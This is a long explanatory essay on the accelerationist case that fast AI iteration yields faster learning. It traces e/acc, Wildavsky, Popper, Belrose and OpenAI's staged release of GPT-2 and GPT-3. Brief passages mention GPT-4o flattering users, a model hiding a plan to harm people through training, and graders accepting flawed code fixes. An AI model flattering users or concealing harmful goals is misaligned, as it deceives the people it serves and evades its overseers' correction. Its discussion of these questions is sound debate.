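# The accelerationist argument that fast iteration in AI yields faster learning

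## What accelerationists in AI believe and where the learning argument fits

Accelerationism, in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), is the view that people should develop and spread AI faster, or at least should not deliberately slow it down. Its best-known form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began in 2022 and treats faster technological progress as a moral cause. Some accelerationists appeal to physics, some point to the lives that better medicine could save, and others fear China or a handful of very large companies. The argument from learning, which does not depend on these other reasons, is that people find out what a technology does by using it, so a society that tries more things in less time learns more, including how to make the technology safe.

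### From Warwick to Silicon Valley

The word "accelerationism" is older than the AI movement. In 1972 the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari wondered whether the way past capitalism might be to "accelerate the process" instead of withdrawing from it. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land led a group at the University of Warwick, the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, which argued that capitalism would keep revolutionising itself until machine intelligence overtook humanity and eliminated it. The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the name "accelerationism" in 2010, in a book that attacked the tendency. Left-wing writers then used the word for a programme of moving beyond capitalism through automation, and far-right extremists used it for violence meant to bring society down. Both uses survive and cause a good deal of confusion.

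The accelerationist movement in AI dates from May 2022, when a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism" (e/acc), according to Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The name plays on effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and that had come to worry about AI catastrophe. Jezos recalled in a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) that the founders met in Twitter's audio rooms and bonded by "ripping on EAs and AI safety". *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published by Jezos and bayeslord on 10 July 2022, set out the doctrine in point form. In December 2023, *Forbes* revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

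By then the movement was holding parties. In *The Automation Race*, the journalist Kevin Roose described one at a San Francisco nightclub in late 2023, where a banner read "Accelerate or Die". The movement also had a rich supporter in Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. On 16 October 2023 he posted a manifesto that named Beff, bayeslord and Land among its "patron saints".

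Land is an odd figure for today's accelerationists to revere. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" but writes that the machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is". The philosopher Vincent Lê, in an essay on Land quoted at length in Science and Culture's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), holds that Land's ideas "radically diverge" from what is now called accelerationism. Older accelerationists noticed the difference early. When the investor Garry Tan insisted that e/acc was nonpartisan and that its core was technological optimism, Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) treated this as an admission that the newcomers were centrists.

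### Trial, selection and growth in the founding texts

Beff and bayeslord begin with an idea from thermodynamics, the physicist Jeremy England's dissipative adaptation, in which matter rearranges itself to draw more energy from its surroundings. They infer that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work) and converts it to entropy. In their view, life does this, intelligence does it better, and firms and states do it on a larger scale. They also consider capitalism a form of intelligence, because it steers resources towards whatever proves useful. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help the process along.

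What tends to happen is a weak guide to what people ought to do, as a reader pointed out in a comment under the post. By the same reasoning, a doctor could decline to treat a patient's cancer because death returns nutrients to nature.

A different strand of the post bears more directly on learning. Beff and bayeslord cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, a result in population genetics, which they state as follows: average fitness in a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. In its simplest form, where each variant grows at its own constant rate and nothing else intervenes,

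rate of change of the average growth rate = variance of the growth rates.

Suppose half the bakeries in a town, by turnover, grow by 1% a year and the other half by 3%. The average growth rate is 2%, and it rises slowly as the faster-growing half gains share. If the rates are instead 0% and 4%, the average still starts at 2%, but the spread is twice as large and the variance four times as large, so the average at first rises four times as fast. If every bakery grows by exactly 2%, selection cannot raise the average.

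Beff and bayeslord conclude from this that people should keep the freedom to experiment, and that the market should find the uses of new technologies. They argue that regulators rely on crude models of a chaotic system they can only partly observe, and try to make it manageable by suppressing the variety that allows it to adapt. In a footnote, they extend the idea to government and picture an archipelago of small "network states" that compete for members and capital until a few workable models emerge.

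This carries over to AI only in part. Selection is not quite the same as learning, since better bakeries can take a failed bakery's customers without anyone understanding why it failed. Fitness in the theorem means capacity to grow, and a harmful product can still sell very well. The theorem also assumes that the population survives when some of its members fail, so it gives some support to running many small, separate trials but very little to a trial whose failure would affect everyone.

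Andreessen reaches a similar conclusion through economics. He calls the market economy "a discovery machine" and draws on Friedrich Hayek's knowledge problem, which holds that the people closest to the buyer have the information that matters and no central planner can collect it. Under market discipline, he argues, a seller who finds no buyer either learns and changes or leaves the business. He writes that technology and markets together make natural selection work for us "in the realm of ideas".

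The manifesto's central aim is growth. Andreessen says growth can come from population, natural resources or technology. He concludes that only technology can sustain it, because developed societies are losing people and natural resources are limited. He defines accelerationism as the "conscious and deliberate propulsion" of technological development. He names the Precautionary Principle as an enemy. This is roughly the rule that people should hold back a new activity until they have good grounds to think it safe. He blames it for stopping the spread of civilian nuclear power and says it would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire.

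Neither text argues that releasing AI quickly makes AI safer. Buyers punish faults that they notice and that affect them, but a harm that falls on a bystander or appears ten years later may not affect sales. The argument that markets discover what people want therefore needs a further step to show that use reveals what is dangerous. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had supplied that step decades earlier.

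### The separate arguments for speed

Anyone who cares mainly about people will find little reassurance in the argument from physics. Beff and bayeslord say that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so a civilisation of machines would count as a success. People who find that repellent can still want faster AI for other reasons.

Many accelerationists oppose slowing AI because they think people would die as a result. Andreessen writes that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths, and he calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". A participant in the online discussion *what is up with e acc* described most adherents as apolitical people who see a ban on AI much as others would see a ban on penicillin. Another participant doubted this and thought many of them were more interested in AI as humanity's successor. The argument depends on comparing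 the expected deaths from delay with the expected deaths from a catastrophe that delay might prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a year's delay leads to one million deaths and that a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive. The delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a delay would reduce the danger. According to the participant who drew the penicillin comparison, accelerationists consider a rogue AI vanishingly unlikely, or at least unlikely enough for the lives saved to outweigh the risk.

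Rivalry with China is a different kind of reason to accelerate. Andreessen warns that technologically weak democracies lose to autocratic rivals. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) quotes the investor Gene Munster, who in September 2026 invoked the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing on whatever the other does, although both would gain from stopping together. This is a reason not to slow down alone, and it is much weaker if both countries can slow down at once and check on each other.

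Another accelerationist concern is concentrated power. Roose found that e/acc's adherents wanted developers to publish AI software openly so that big corporations could not control it. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, made a milder version of this argument in 2026. He supported independent evaluation of AI systems but opposed limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves, because "preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective". This argument supports wide access to AI but is less relevant to whether the most advanced systems should improve quickly.

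The argument from learning differs from all of these because evidence can test its claim that more trials in less time produce more usable knowledge, about dangers as well as benefits. A person may accept it without caring about the entropy argument, or accept the argument about the race with China and reject the one from learning. Some of the arguments conflict in practice. People who fear China tend to favour secrecy, while those who fear corporate power favour publishing models that Chinese laboratories can copy. Learning depends on people reporting their failures, which a company in a race has reasons to hide.

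Critics often pass over the argument from learning. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) lists e/acc's main arguments as growth, free markets, infinite human wants and a feedback loop between intelligence and energy, and objects most strongly to the "blind faith in markets". That objection may well be right, but it doesn't refute the argument from learning, because a public laboratory could also learn by trial and error.

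### The vocabulary of learning and harm

An iteration is one round of building something, trying it, observing the result and correcting it. A cook who tastes a soup, adds salt and tastes again has completed one. The learning cycle is the time from a failure to a correction that somebody has checked and put in place. For the soup it takes a minute. For a dangerous road junction it can take years, because the council has to gather crash reports, engineers have to redesign the junction, and someone has to confirm that there are fewer crashes. Fast iteration does not guarantee a short learning cycle. A cook who serves a new soup every night but never hears from the diners iterates quickly and learns almost nothing about what they like.

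A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next. Arguments about trial and error concentrate on the newest models because people have had the least time to study them.

Irreversible harm, such as a death, is harm that nobody can undo within any useful time, whatever resources they use. Societies accept some irreversible harm. Cars kill people, and the survivors use what they learn from crashes to build better cars and roads. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A large enough asteroid strike, for example, would leave no one to learn from it. Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names for what he calls a campaign of demoralisation against technology. Opponents of acceleration see existential risk as the point at which learning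 from mistakes stops working.

### Who holds the position in late 2026

The case for speed has powerful supporters. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower progress at the frontier, President Donald Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying the world as a "hoax". Asianet Newsable reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Trump by telephone, before an applauding audience, that "we're not going to let that happen". The Department of Defense had already posted the slogan "Americanism, not Effective Altruism", according to The New Republic's *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups are amplifying online attacks on people who warn about AI. Who promotes an argument has no bearing on whether it is true, but this amplification is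 a reason not to treat the volume of posts as a measure of support.

Jannis Brühl writes in *KI in den USA* that the idea that AI endangers humanity's existence has become mainstream. He treats accelerationism as one of two wild, conflicting Silicon Valley ideologies.

Someone can reject the accelerationist label and philosophy and still want faster AI. Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who comments on AI to nearly 60,000 followers, put "e/acc" in his profile in 2022 and removed it within a year. He told the podcaster Liron Shapira in 2026 that he had wanted AI to happen faster and had assumed that was all accelerationism meant. Then he read Land, and disliked the emphasis on a post-human future and the fascism he saw attached to the movement. His views on AI barely softened. He still wants it sooner, and he puts the chance of AI doom by 2050 at zero because he thinks somebody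 has to pay for every data centre and the physical world moves slowly. His case does not show how many others have left the movement.

There are four competing views about learning. Advocates of fast trial and error hold that a society becomes safer by trying many things quickly and correcting what goes wrong. AI companies have practised a more cautious version, releasing systems to users in steps and using what they observe to correct the next one. Critics of both approaches object that some errors are irreversible, so the trial that would teach the lesson may be too dangerous to run. Supporters of pacing want to limit the speed of frontier progress so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Not all of them see themselves as opponents of acceleration. For example, *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) uses the tagline "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

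## The case for learning by fast trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, who taught political science at Berkeley, argued for years that societies become safe by taking risks and correcting their mistakes. Writers who want AI to move faster have taken over much of his reasoning, often without setting it out in full. Their claims fit together in six steps:

1. Nobody can foresee all the failures of a new technology by thinking about it.
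2. Using the technology reveals failures that thinking missed.
3. Failures that come early, while few people depend on the technology, are cheap.
4. Each correction improves the next trial.
5. More trials in a year therefore give more knowledge in a year.
6. Delay therefore postpones safety along with the benefits.

Steps 5 and 6 are conclusions. Step 5 also depends on the assumption, missing from steps 1 to 4, that rushing a trial does not greatly reduce what people learn from it.

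### Popper and the limits of foresight

The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) gave an argument for the first step, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* summarises. What people know affects what they do, and knowledge grows. Nobody can know in advance what people will discover, so nobody can predict the course of society. The dangers of a technology depend partly on such discoveries. For example, the engineers who designed e-mail could hardly have listed the frauds that people would later commit with it.

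Popper was attacking thinkers, including Marx, who claimed to have found the laws of history. His argument shows that some failures will be surprises, but many others are predictable. Before building a bridge, an engineer can calculate the load at which it will collapse.

Popper's practical advice was "piecemeal social engineering". Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* quotes a passage from *The Poverty of Historicism* in which his reformer makes small adjustments and compares the results with what he expected, because "we can learn only from our mistakes". Popper counted even the opening of a new shop as a small social experiment. He also told the reformer to avoid changes so large and complex that nobody could tell which cause had which effect. His advice therefore supports small changes more clearly than fast ones. For example, a company that alters a model's training data, tools and safety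 filters in the same month will struggle to tell which change caused a new fault.

Small steps can also go badly. The writer at Econlib points to American health care, which developed through a series of fixes, each creating problems for the next to solve. He borrows David Epstein's distinction between "kind" learning environments, where feedback is quick and accurate and the rules stay the same, and "wicked" ones, where feedback may be late, misleading or absent. Car design is a kind environment, while reforming a whole health system is a wicked one. AI seems to be both. A programmer sees at once that a model's code doesn't run, but a school may need years to find out whether pupils who write essays with a chatbot end up writing worse.

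### Wildavsky's defence of error

On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky wrote to the magazine *American Scientist* to defend his earlier article, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) attacked the rule that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against error. He later attributed that rule to David Pearce, who wanted to keep technologies out of use until somebody had solved the problems they create.

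Wildavsky's objection is partly logical, because people who must know how something will turn out before they do it can never do anything new. He also quotes the social scientist Herbert Simon, who conceded that learning from experience is costly but thought that trying to anticipate experience through research was also costly, and often much less reliable.

The rest of the objection, which is the source of steps 4 and 5, concerns what happens over time. First models are rarely reliable, and people remove the bugs as they gain experience. The fewer the trials, the fewer mistakes there are to learn from and "the more error remains uncorrected". Later users benefit from the corrections, but people can't use lessons from the first generation to improve the second if nobody builds the first.

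Wildavsky's *Searching for Safety* (1988) expanded the letter into a theory with two strategies. Anticipation means predicting and preventing harms. Resilience is the ability to recover from harms and learn from them. Speed was part of the theory from the beginning. Wildavsky associates resilience with "decentralized, rapidly moving trial and error" and anticipation with slow, central regulation (quoted in Short's *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, 1990).

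In an article for Econlib, Wildavsky and Adam Wildavsky explain that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making matters worse. Resilience requires much less prediction, but it does require a stock of general resources such as wealth, knowledge and organisation. For example, a town that builds a flood wall has to guess how high the water will come, while one with savings, boats and trained crews can cope with a flood and will also be better prepared for a fire.

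Wildavsky preferred resilience in most cases, but according to Short, he favoured anticipation where people can predict a change well and know what to do about it. He also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His case for resilience rested partly on what he called the rule of sacrifice, by which the whole stays safe because its parts take risks. For instance, small firms fail and the economy adapts. The rule holds only if the failure of one part doesn't bring down the parts that back it up. In his letter, he applied this reasoning to energy, saying he would want to limit nuclear power if it were likely to dominate the industry. By that standard, a thousand companies building products on the same three AI models are running far fewer than a thousand independent trials.

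Wildavsky's best evidence was that societies had become safer while they kept introducing new hazards. He inferred that the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thinks this goes too far, because many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and because governments helped to lower death rates by monitoring public health, which is a form of anticipation. He also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms for society as a whole and gives little weight to who gets which. The company that learns from an early failure may lose little by it, even if the failure seriously injures someone.

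The American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2024) has already applied Wildavsky's ideas to AI law, using them to argue against SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed. It objected that the bill relied on a government committee to choose the right safety measures. That is a fair worry about anticipation, but it leaves open whether companies would find the right measures by trial and error.

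### Who has to prove what

In 2004 Max More drafted a "proactionary principle" as a reply to the precautionary principle, which Andreessen later named as an enemy. More was a leading figure in the extropian movement, which wanted to use technology to extend human life and abilities. He cared most about the burden of proof. In the revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), he puts that burden on those who want to restrict a technology and asks them to count the opportunities a restriction would destroy. He says people should think ahead but also learn "by acting", and that halting a technology takes away their chance to learn from diverse experiments. Kevin Kelly, who discusses More's drafts on his website The Technium, adds that doing nothing has downsides of its own, which may become visible only over time.

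More does accept restrictions in proportion to the danger when a harm is both reasonably likely and severe. He gives irreversible effects priority over temporary ones, but he also puts known threats ahead of hypothetical ones. An AI catastrophe would be irreversible, but it is hypothetical because it has never happened. The two priorities therefore conflict, and More does not explain how to choose between them.

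The policy analyst Adam Thierer turned a similar idea into advice for regulators. *Searching for Safety* inspired his book on "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a strong case that serious harm will follow. He has since extended the principle to AI.

A default like this matters most when there is little evidence. If nobody knows whether a product is dangerous, a precautionary regulator keeps it off the market, while a permissionless one allows it. The argument from learning is a good reason to allow it if use will produce the missing evidence before the harm becomes large. People disagree about whether that would happen with the newest AI models.

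Wildavsky had another reason to think that delay reduces safety as well as comfort. Richer people live longer, so anything that slows growth may shorten lives. The two Wildavskys cite an estimate by Peter Huber that a 15% rise in income protects a 45-year-old manufacturing worker about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. *Risks in the Modern World*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, concludes that a safety rule should save more people than it kills. Figures like Huber's need some care, because better-paid people also tend to differ in schooling and habits, which a pay rise doesn't quickly change.

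### Belrose on pausing and feedback

Nora Belrose (2023) applied the argument specifically to AI in *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay for a September 2023 online debate about whether governments should pause AI development. She focuses on alignment research, which tries to build AI systems whose goal is to do what their operators want. She writes that it is nearly impossible to get any complex system right on the first try, so researchers have to observe how a system behaves, choose a correction when something is wrong, and apply it. She argues that a pause would break this feedback loop by leaving them with nothing stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to test their ideas on.

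Belrose cites the history of alignment research as evidence. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they mostly worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments. She thinks this work achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She expects a pause to bring another such period, in which plausible errors become orthodoxy because no experiment refutes them.

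The comparison is weaker than it looks because researchers before 2020 had no capable language model, whereas researchers during a pause would have the models that already existed. A commenter under *AI pause will likely backfire* doubted that alignment research needs larger models. The disagreement is about how much researchers can still learn from existing models. Belrose found it hard to imagine how GPT-4 could be much better aligned than it was. If she was right, researchers had little left to learn from it and needed a stronger model. Otherwise, they could have made good use of a pause by finding out why she was wrong.

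Belrose is also optimistic about how easily people can correct an AI system. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, whereas parents cannot see or adjust the connections in a child's brain. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly works out which small change to each number would most improve the system's score and makes that change. Belrose argues that a secret plan to harm people would be unlikely to survive this process because it would do nothing to raise the score. However, training can only push against behaviour that lowers the score, so much depends on what the score measures. People can also read all the numbers in a network without understanding what they do together.

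### The danger of a sudden jump

Belrose's other main argument is that AI capabilities could jump suddenly when a pause ends. Most proposals would pause the training of AI models but not the development of chips. She assumes that the computing power a dollar buys would keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did between 2006 and 2021. A dollar would then buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use this accumulated improvement, called a hardware overhang, to train far stronger models almost immediately.

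A jump like that would be dangerous because, like a pause, it would damage the feedback loop. People would have little time to see what the new system did and correct it. If progress is gradual, each system is only modestly more powerful than the last, and researchers can use well-tested systems from one generation to help align the next. Belrose thinks nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps, and she expects progress to be gradual if nobody interferes.

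The commenter who doubted the need for larger models agreed that a jump was more likely if governments stopped everything and then removed all limits. Governments could instead lift the limits in stages. Belrose anticipates this option and argues that it would only soften the problem, because the hardware available to developers would still improve faster than without a pause, and that politics would probably make the exit hasty or haphazard.

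The size of the jump after a pause depends heavily on how long the pause lasts. At Belrose's rate of doubling, chips would be about 32% better value after one year and 1,500% better, or sixteenfold, after ten. Developers would also have a backlog of better training methods and unspent money, so the real jump after one year would be larger than the chip figure implies, but still far less than sixteenfold.

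Her argument also supports something a little different from acceleration. In her account, small steps and time to examine each one protect people. Slow, steady progress provides both, but they may be lost when progress is so fast that the next system arrives before anyone has finished testing the last.

### Reed and Barnett on learning from the world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that, for most skills, AI companies could not learn what they need without releasing anything. He disputes the idea that AI systems shut inside a data centre could improve themselves until they were better than people at everything. An AI system gets good at what it can practise, he says, and for most work the necessary data does not yet exist.

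For most jobs, AI companies have text that describes the work but no record of anyone doing it, so learning more from each record wouldn't help. Reed compares training on these descriptions to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Computer code is an exception because the text is the work itself.

Simulation doesn't solve the problem either, in his view, because a system can't judge its success at a task it doesn't understand. He notes that software maintainers would reject almost half the fixes that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a well-known programming test. Some information, such as what customers will choose when offered a new product, doesn't exist until people act. Reed acknowledges that this is close to Hayek's point about markets. He has run into the problem himself when playing the board game Twilight Imperium. He prepares for weeks, but the twelve-hour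 games depart from his plans within about five minutes.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, disagrees, saying in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that "the market economy will find a way" around a shortage of data. He expects AI systems to master a general method of learning in digital environments, after which they would need only a little real-world experience. He argues that a far more efficient method of learning must be possible because a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours.

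Reed is writing about ability and makes no claim about safety, but an accelerationist can extend his reasoning. If laboratory tests are a poor guide to how well a model will do a job, they may be an equally poor guide to what it will do wrong, which would support step 2. Reed's argument is also awkward for anyone who wants speed, since he thinks learning from the world takes "serial time", one event after another. He welcomes this because it would slow the arrival of superintelligence.

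Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds practice tasks for AI models, applies the argument to safety. He says that aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them on a large scale, noticed what went wrong and fixed it in the next version, not because of long pauses for abstract thought or narrow laboratory work. He sees the same pattern in language models, which have become better at doing what users want and at keeping to their safety guidelines. He would accept a one-year pause if it cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but he doubts that any pause would come close to that.

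In all his historical examples, as with car crashes, people survived to use the lesson. The examples also support wide use more than rapid invention. People could gain much experience with today's AI models in hospitals, schools and offices while developers kept the most advanced models at their current capabilities.

A reader who agreed with Barnett that societies adapt to a technology as it spreads asked why he would want it to come faster, since rapid change is harder to adapt to. Suppose a university needs a year to redesign its exams around what a chatbot can do, and chatbots improve noticeably every three months. The new exams will be four generations out of date when they are first used. Barnett can answer that some people adapt much faster than universities, and that early experience helps even the slow ones. But people can learn more each year and still fall further behind if the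 technology changes faster than they learn.

### What faster releases buy

The case for speed is easier to judge with some numbers, which are invented here for illustration. Count the lessons that a company learns in a year as

lessons per year = releases × faults found per release × share of faults corrected.

Suppose one company releases a new model every month, finds three faults in each and corrects 80% of them. If each corrected fault counts as a lesson, the company learns 12 × 3 × 0.8 = 28.8 lessons in a year. Another company releases one model a year, studies it more carefully, finds ten faults and corrects 95% of them. It learns 1 × 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 lessons. The monthly company learns about three times as much over the year, though only a quarter as much from each release. If it found just one fault per release, it would still learn about as much as the other company.

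Now suppose that each fault takes three months to show. The monthly company releases a model at the end of each month, so by the end of December the faults of only the first nine have shown, and it has learned 9 × 3 × 0.8 = 21.6 lessons. The yearly company loses no lessons to the delay because it released its model at the start of January.

| | Monthly releases | Yearly release |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found, if they show at once | 36 | 10 |
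| Faults corrected | 28.8 | 9.5 |
| Faults found but left uncorrected | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| Faults corrected in the first year, if they take three months to show | 21.6 | 9.5 |

The monthly company is still well ahead. It returns to 28.8 lessons in its second year, when it discovers the faults from October, November and December. A more lasting problem is that each new model lacks the lessons of the last three. If a fault enters with January's model, the company discovers it at the end of April, just as it releases April's model with the same fault. The first corrected model is May's. If each model is 10% more capable than the one before, April's model has the same fault as January's but is a third more capable.

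That doesn't make yearly releases safer. A company that improved its models at the same rate but released them once a year would put out a model about three times as capable as its last and face all the new faults at once. At a given rate of progress, small and frequent releases look better. But the company could also improve its models more slowly and still release every month. If each model were 2% more capable than the last, April's would be only 6% ahead of January's when the fault was discovered. The arithmetic is therefore a stronger argument for frequent releases than for fast progress.

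The uncorrected faults are harder to interpret. If the releases only exposed faults that already existed, the monthly company benefits from knowing about all 36. If each new model creates new faults, the company adds about seven unrepaired ones every year, while its slower rival adds one every two years. The formula also counts a clumsy sentence and fatal medical advice as one lesson each.

### Four conditions for learning from failure

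The argument holds only if a failure meets four conditions. The first is that someone notices it. A plane crash is obvious, but people may not notice when a model gives slightly worse advice to one group of patients. Monthly releases make such failures harder to notice because users have less time to get to know each model before the next replaces it.

The failure also has to be survivable. Wildavsky recommended sampling the unknown "in small doses", which assumes that people can keep the doses small and that someone will survive to try again.

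The lesson also has to apply to the next system. Belrose's picture of gradual progress relies on this, because researchers can use one generation to help align the next only if the two are similar enough. If half the lessons from each model don't apply to its successor, only 14.4 of the monthly company's 28.8 lessons help.

Finally, somebody has to act on the lesson. As the writer at Econlib points out, accurate feedback achieves nothing if the person who receives it has no incentive to respond. A company may know that its chatbot flatters people and choose not to change it because customers like being flattered.

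Extra releases teach nothing useful if nobody notices the failures, the lessons don't carry over, or nobody acts on them. An unsurvivable failure is worse because it ends the trials, and running more trials each year may only bring it sooner.

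## How AI companies made stepwise release a safety policy

A company can keep its early failures small by starting with a weak system and few users, and notice them by watching what those users do. OpenAI has made this a policy called iterative deployment, in which it releases successive AI systems in steps and uses what it observes to correct the next one. Like the case for fast trial and error, the policy is based on the belief that using a system reveals failures that people would miss by only thinking about it. But the policy also allows the company to hold a system back.

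### Four versions of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts and spam. OpenAI withheld the full model and published a much smaller one.

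By May 2019, OpenAI was calling its plan for GPT-2 "staged release", which would give people time to study each version and judge its effects before the next one came out. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile, four outside research groups studied the model, some of them under a legal agreement that gave them the larger versions early.

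Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. Because the largest version scored only slightly higher than the next largest, OpenAI became more willing to release it. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest version's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

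Most of these findings came from research that the company could have commissioned without publishing anything. Release mainly added the observation that no misuse was visible, which is weak evidence. Solaiman and colleagues had watched public forums where people with little technical skill talked about abusing GPT-2, and they acknowledged that a government's hackers would be much harder to observe. Holding the model back also gained less time than it might have, because a group at Brown University published a similar one.

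Each step was also final. If serious misuse of the May version had appeared in June, OpenAI could have delayed the August version but not recalled the copies already on other people's computers. A company can also lose control of the timetable. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before it published the weights (the trained parameters). According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days later.

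### What customers did with GPT-3

OpenAI kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own machines. From June 2020 it sold access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive a reply. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model: sales would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run something so large, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. It first gave access to a small private group. Developers had to pass a review before their products went live. OpenAI asked them how open-ended the product was, who would use it and how they would prevent misuse.

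Two years later, OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) compared the company's fears with what had happened. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation written with GPT-3 and for malicious software written with Codex, its programming model. It had since caught hundreds of people or groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Some used it to promote dubious medical products, and others to act out racist fantasies.

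OpenAI had limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier influence campaigns had employed people to write long misleading articles. When it let a few customers generate longer texts, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content were the greater risk. This is good evidence for learning from use, because the limit was a sensible idea and only experience showed that it did not work.

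The comparison between feared and actual misuse is harder to trust. OpenAI could count only the misuse it caught, and medical spam is easier to spot than a competent influence campaign, which tries to look like ordinary conversation. The company asked what kinds of incident it might be failing to detect. It also conceded that it had filtered toxic text out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it first thought of the model as an internal research project. It could have foreseen that problem without releasing the model to customers.

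### From a limited trial to wider access

According to the 2022 account, staff test the model before release and try to make it misbehave. The company then admits a small number of users and limits how much text each can generate. It monitors what they do, reviews unusual uses and investigates incidents.

If monitors find a customer producing thousands of advertisements for a fake cancer cure, closing the account stops that customer, and the limit on output will have reduced how many advertisements got out. Staff can use the advertisements to train a classifier, a program that sorts text into permitted and forbidden kinds, which may catch the next offender. They can also change how they train later models, as OpenAI did when it used classifiers built for policing output to remove similar material from its training data. Once OpenAI believed it could detect and respond to misuse, it ended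 the waiting list for the API.

The company can also go backwards, as it did in 2025 when it withdrew an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. The figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from what the company learned from users and how much from what it learned in the laboratory.

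### From practice to doctrine

OpenAI gave the policy a broader justification in 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning without experience was very difficult. It wanted "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", and hoped that deploying weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations in which people had only one chance to succeed.

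OpenAI's other reason, which had little to do with its own learning, was that a gradual transition would give the public and governments time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI also expected to become more cautious as its systems approached AGI. It said it would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment, including "accelerating an unsafe race", came to outweigh the benefits.

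Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* imagines ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI was already limiting access to its models. But OpenAI gave no measure that others could use to tell when the balance had shifted, so it would decide for itself when its promise applied.

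Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* offered a theory of why the policy should work. The company said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, today's systems are useful mainly for practice, and developers should treat them more cautiously than their abilities seem to require. OpenAI now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and concluded that developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one. If progress is continuous, the company argued, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

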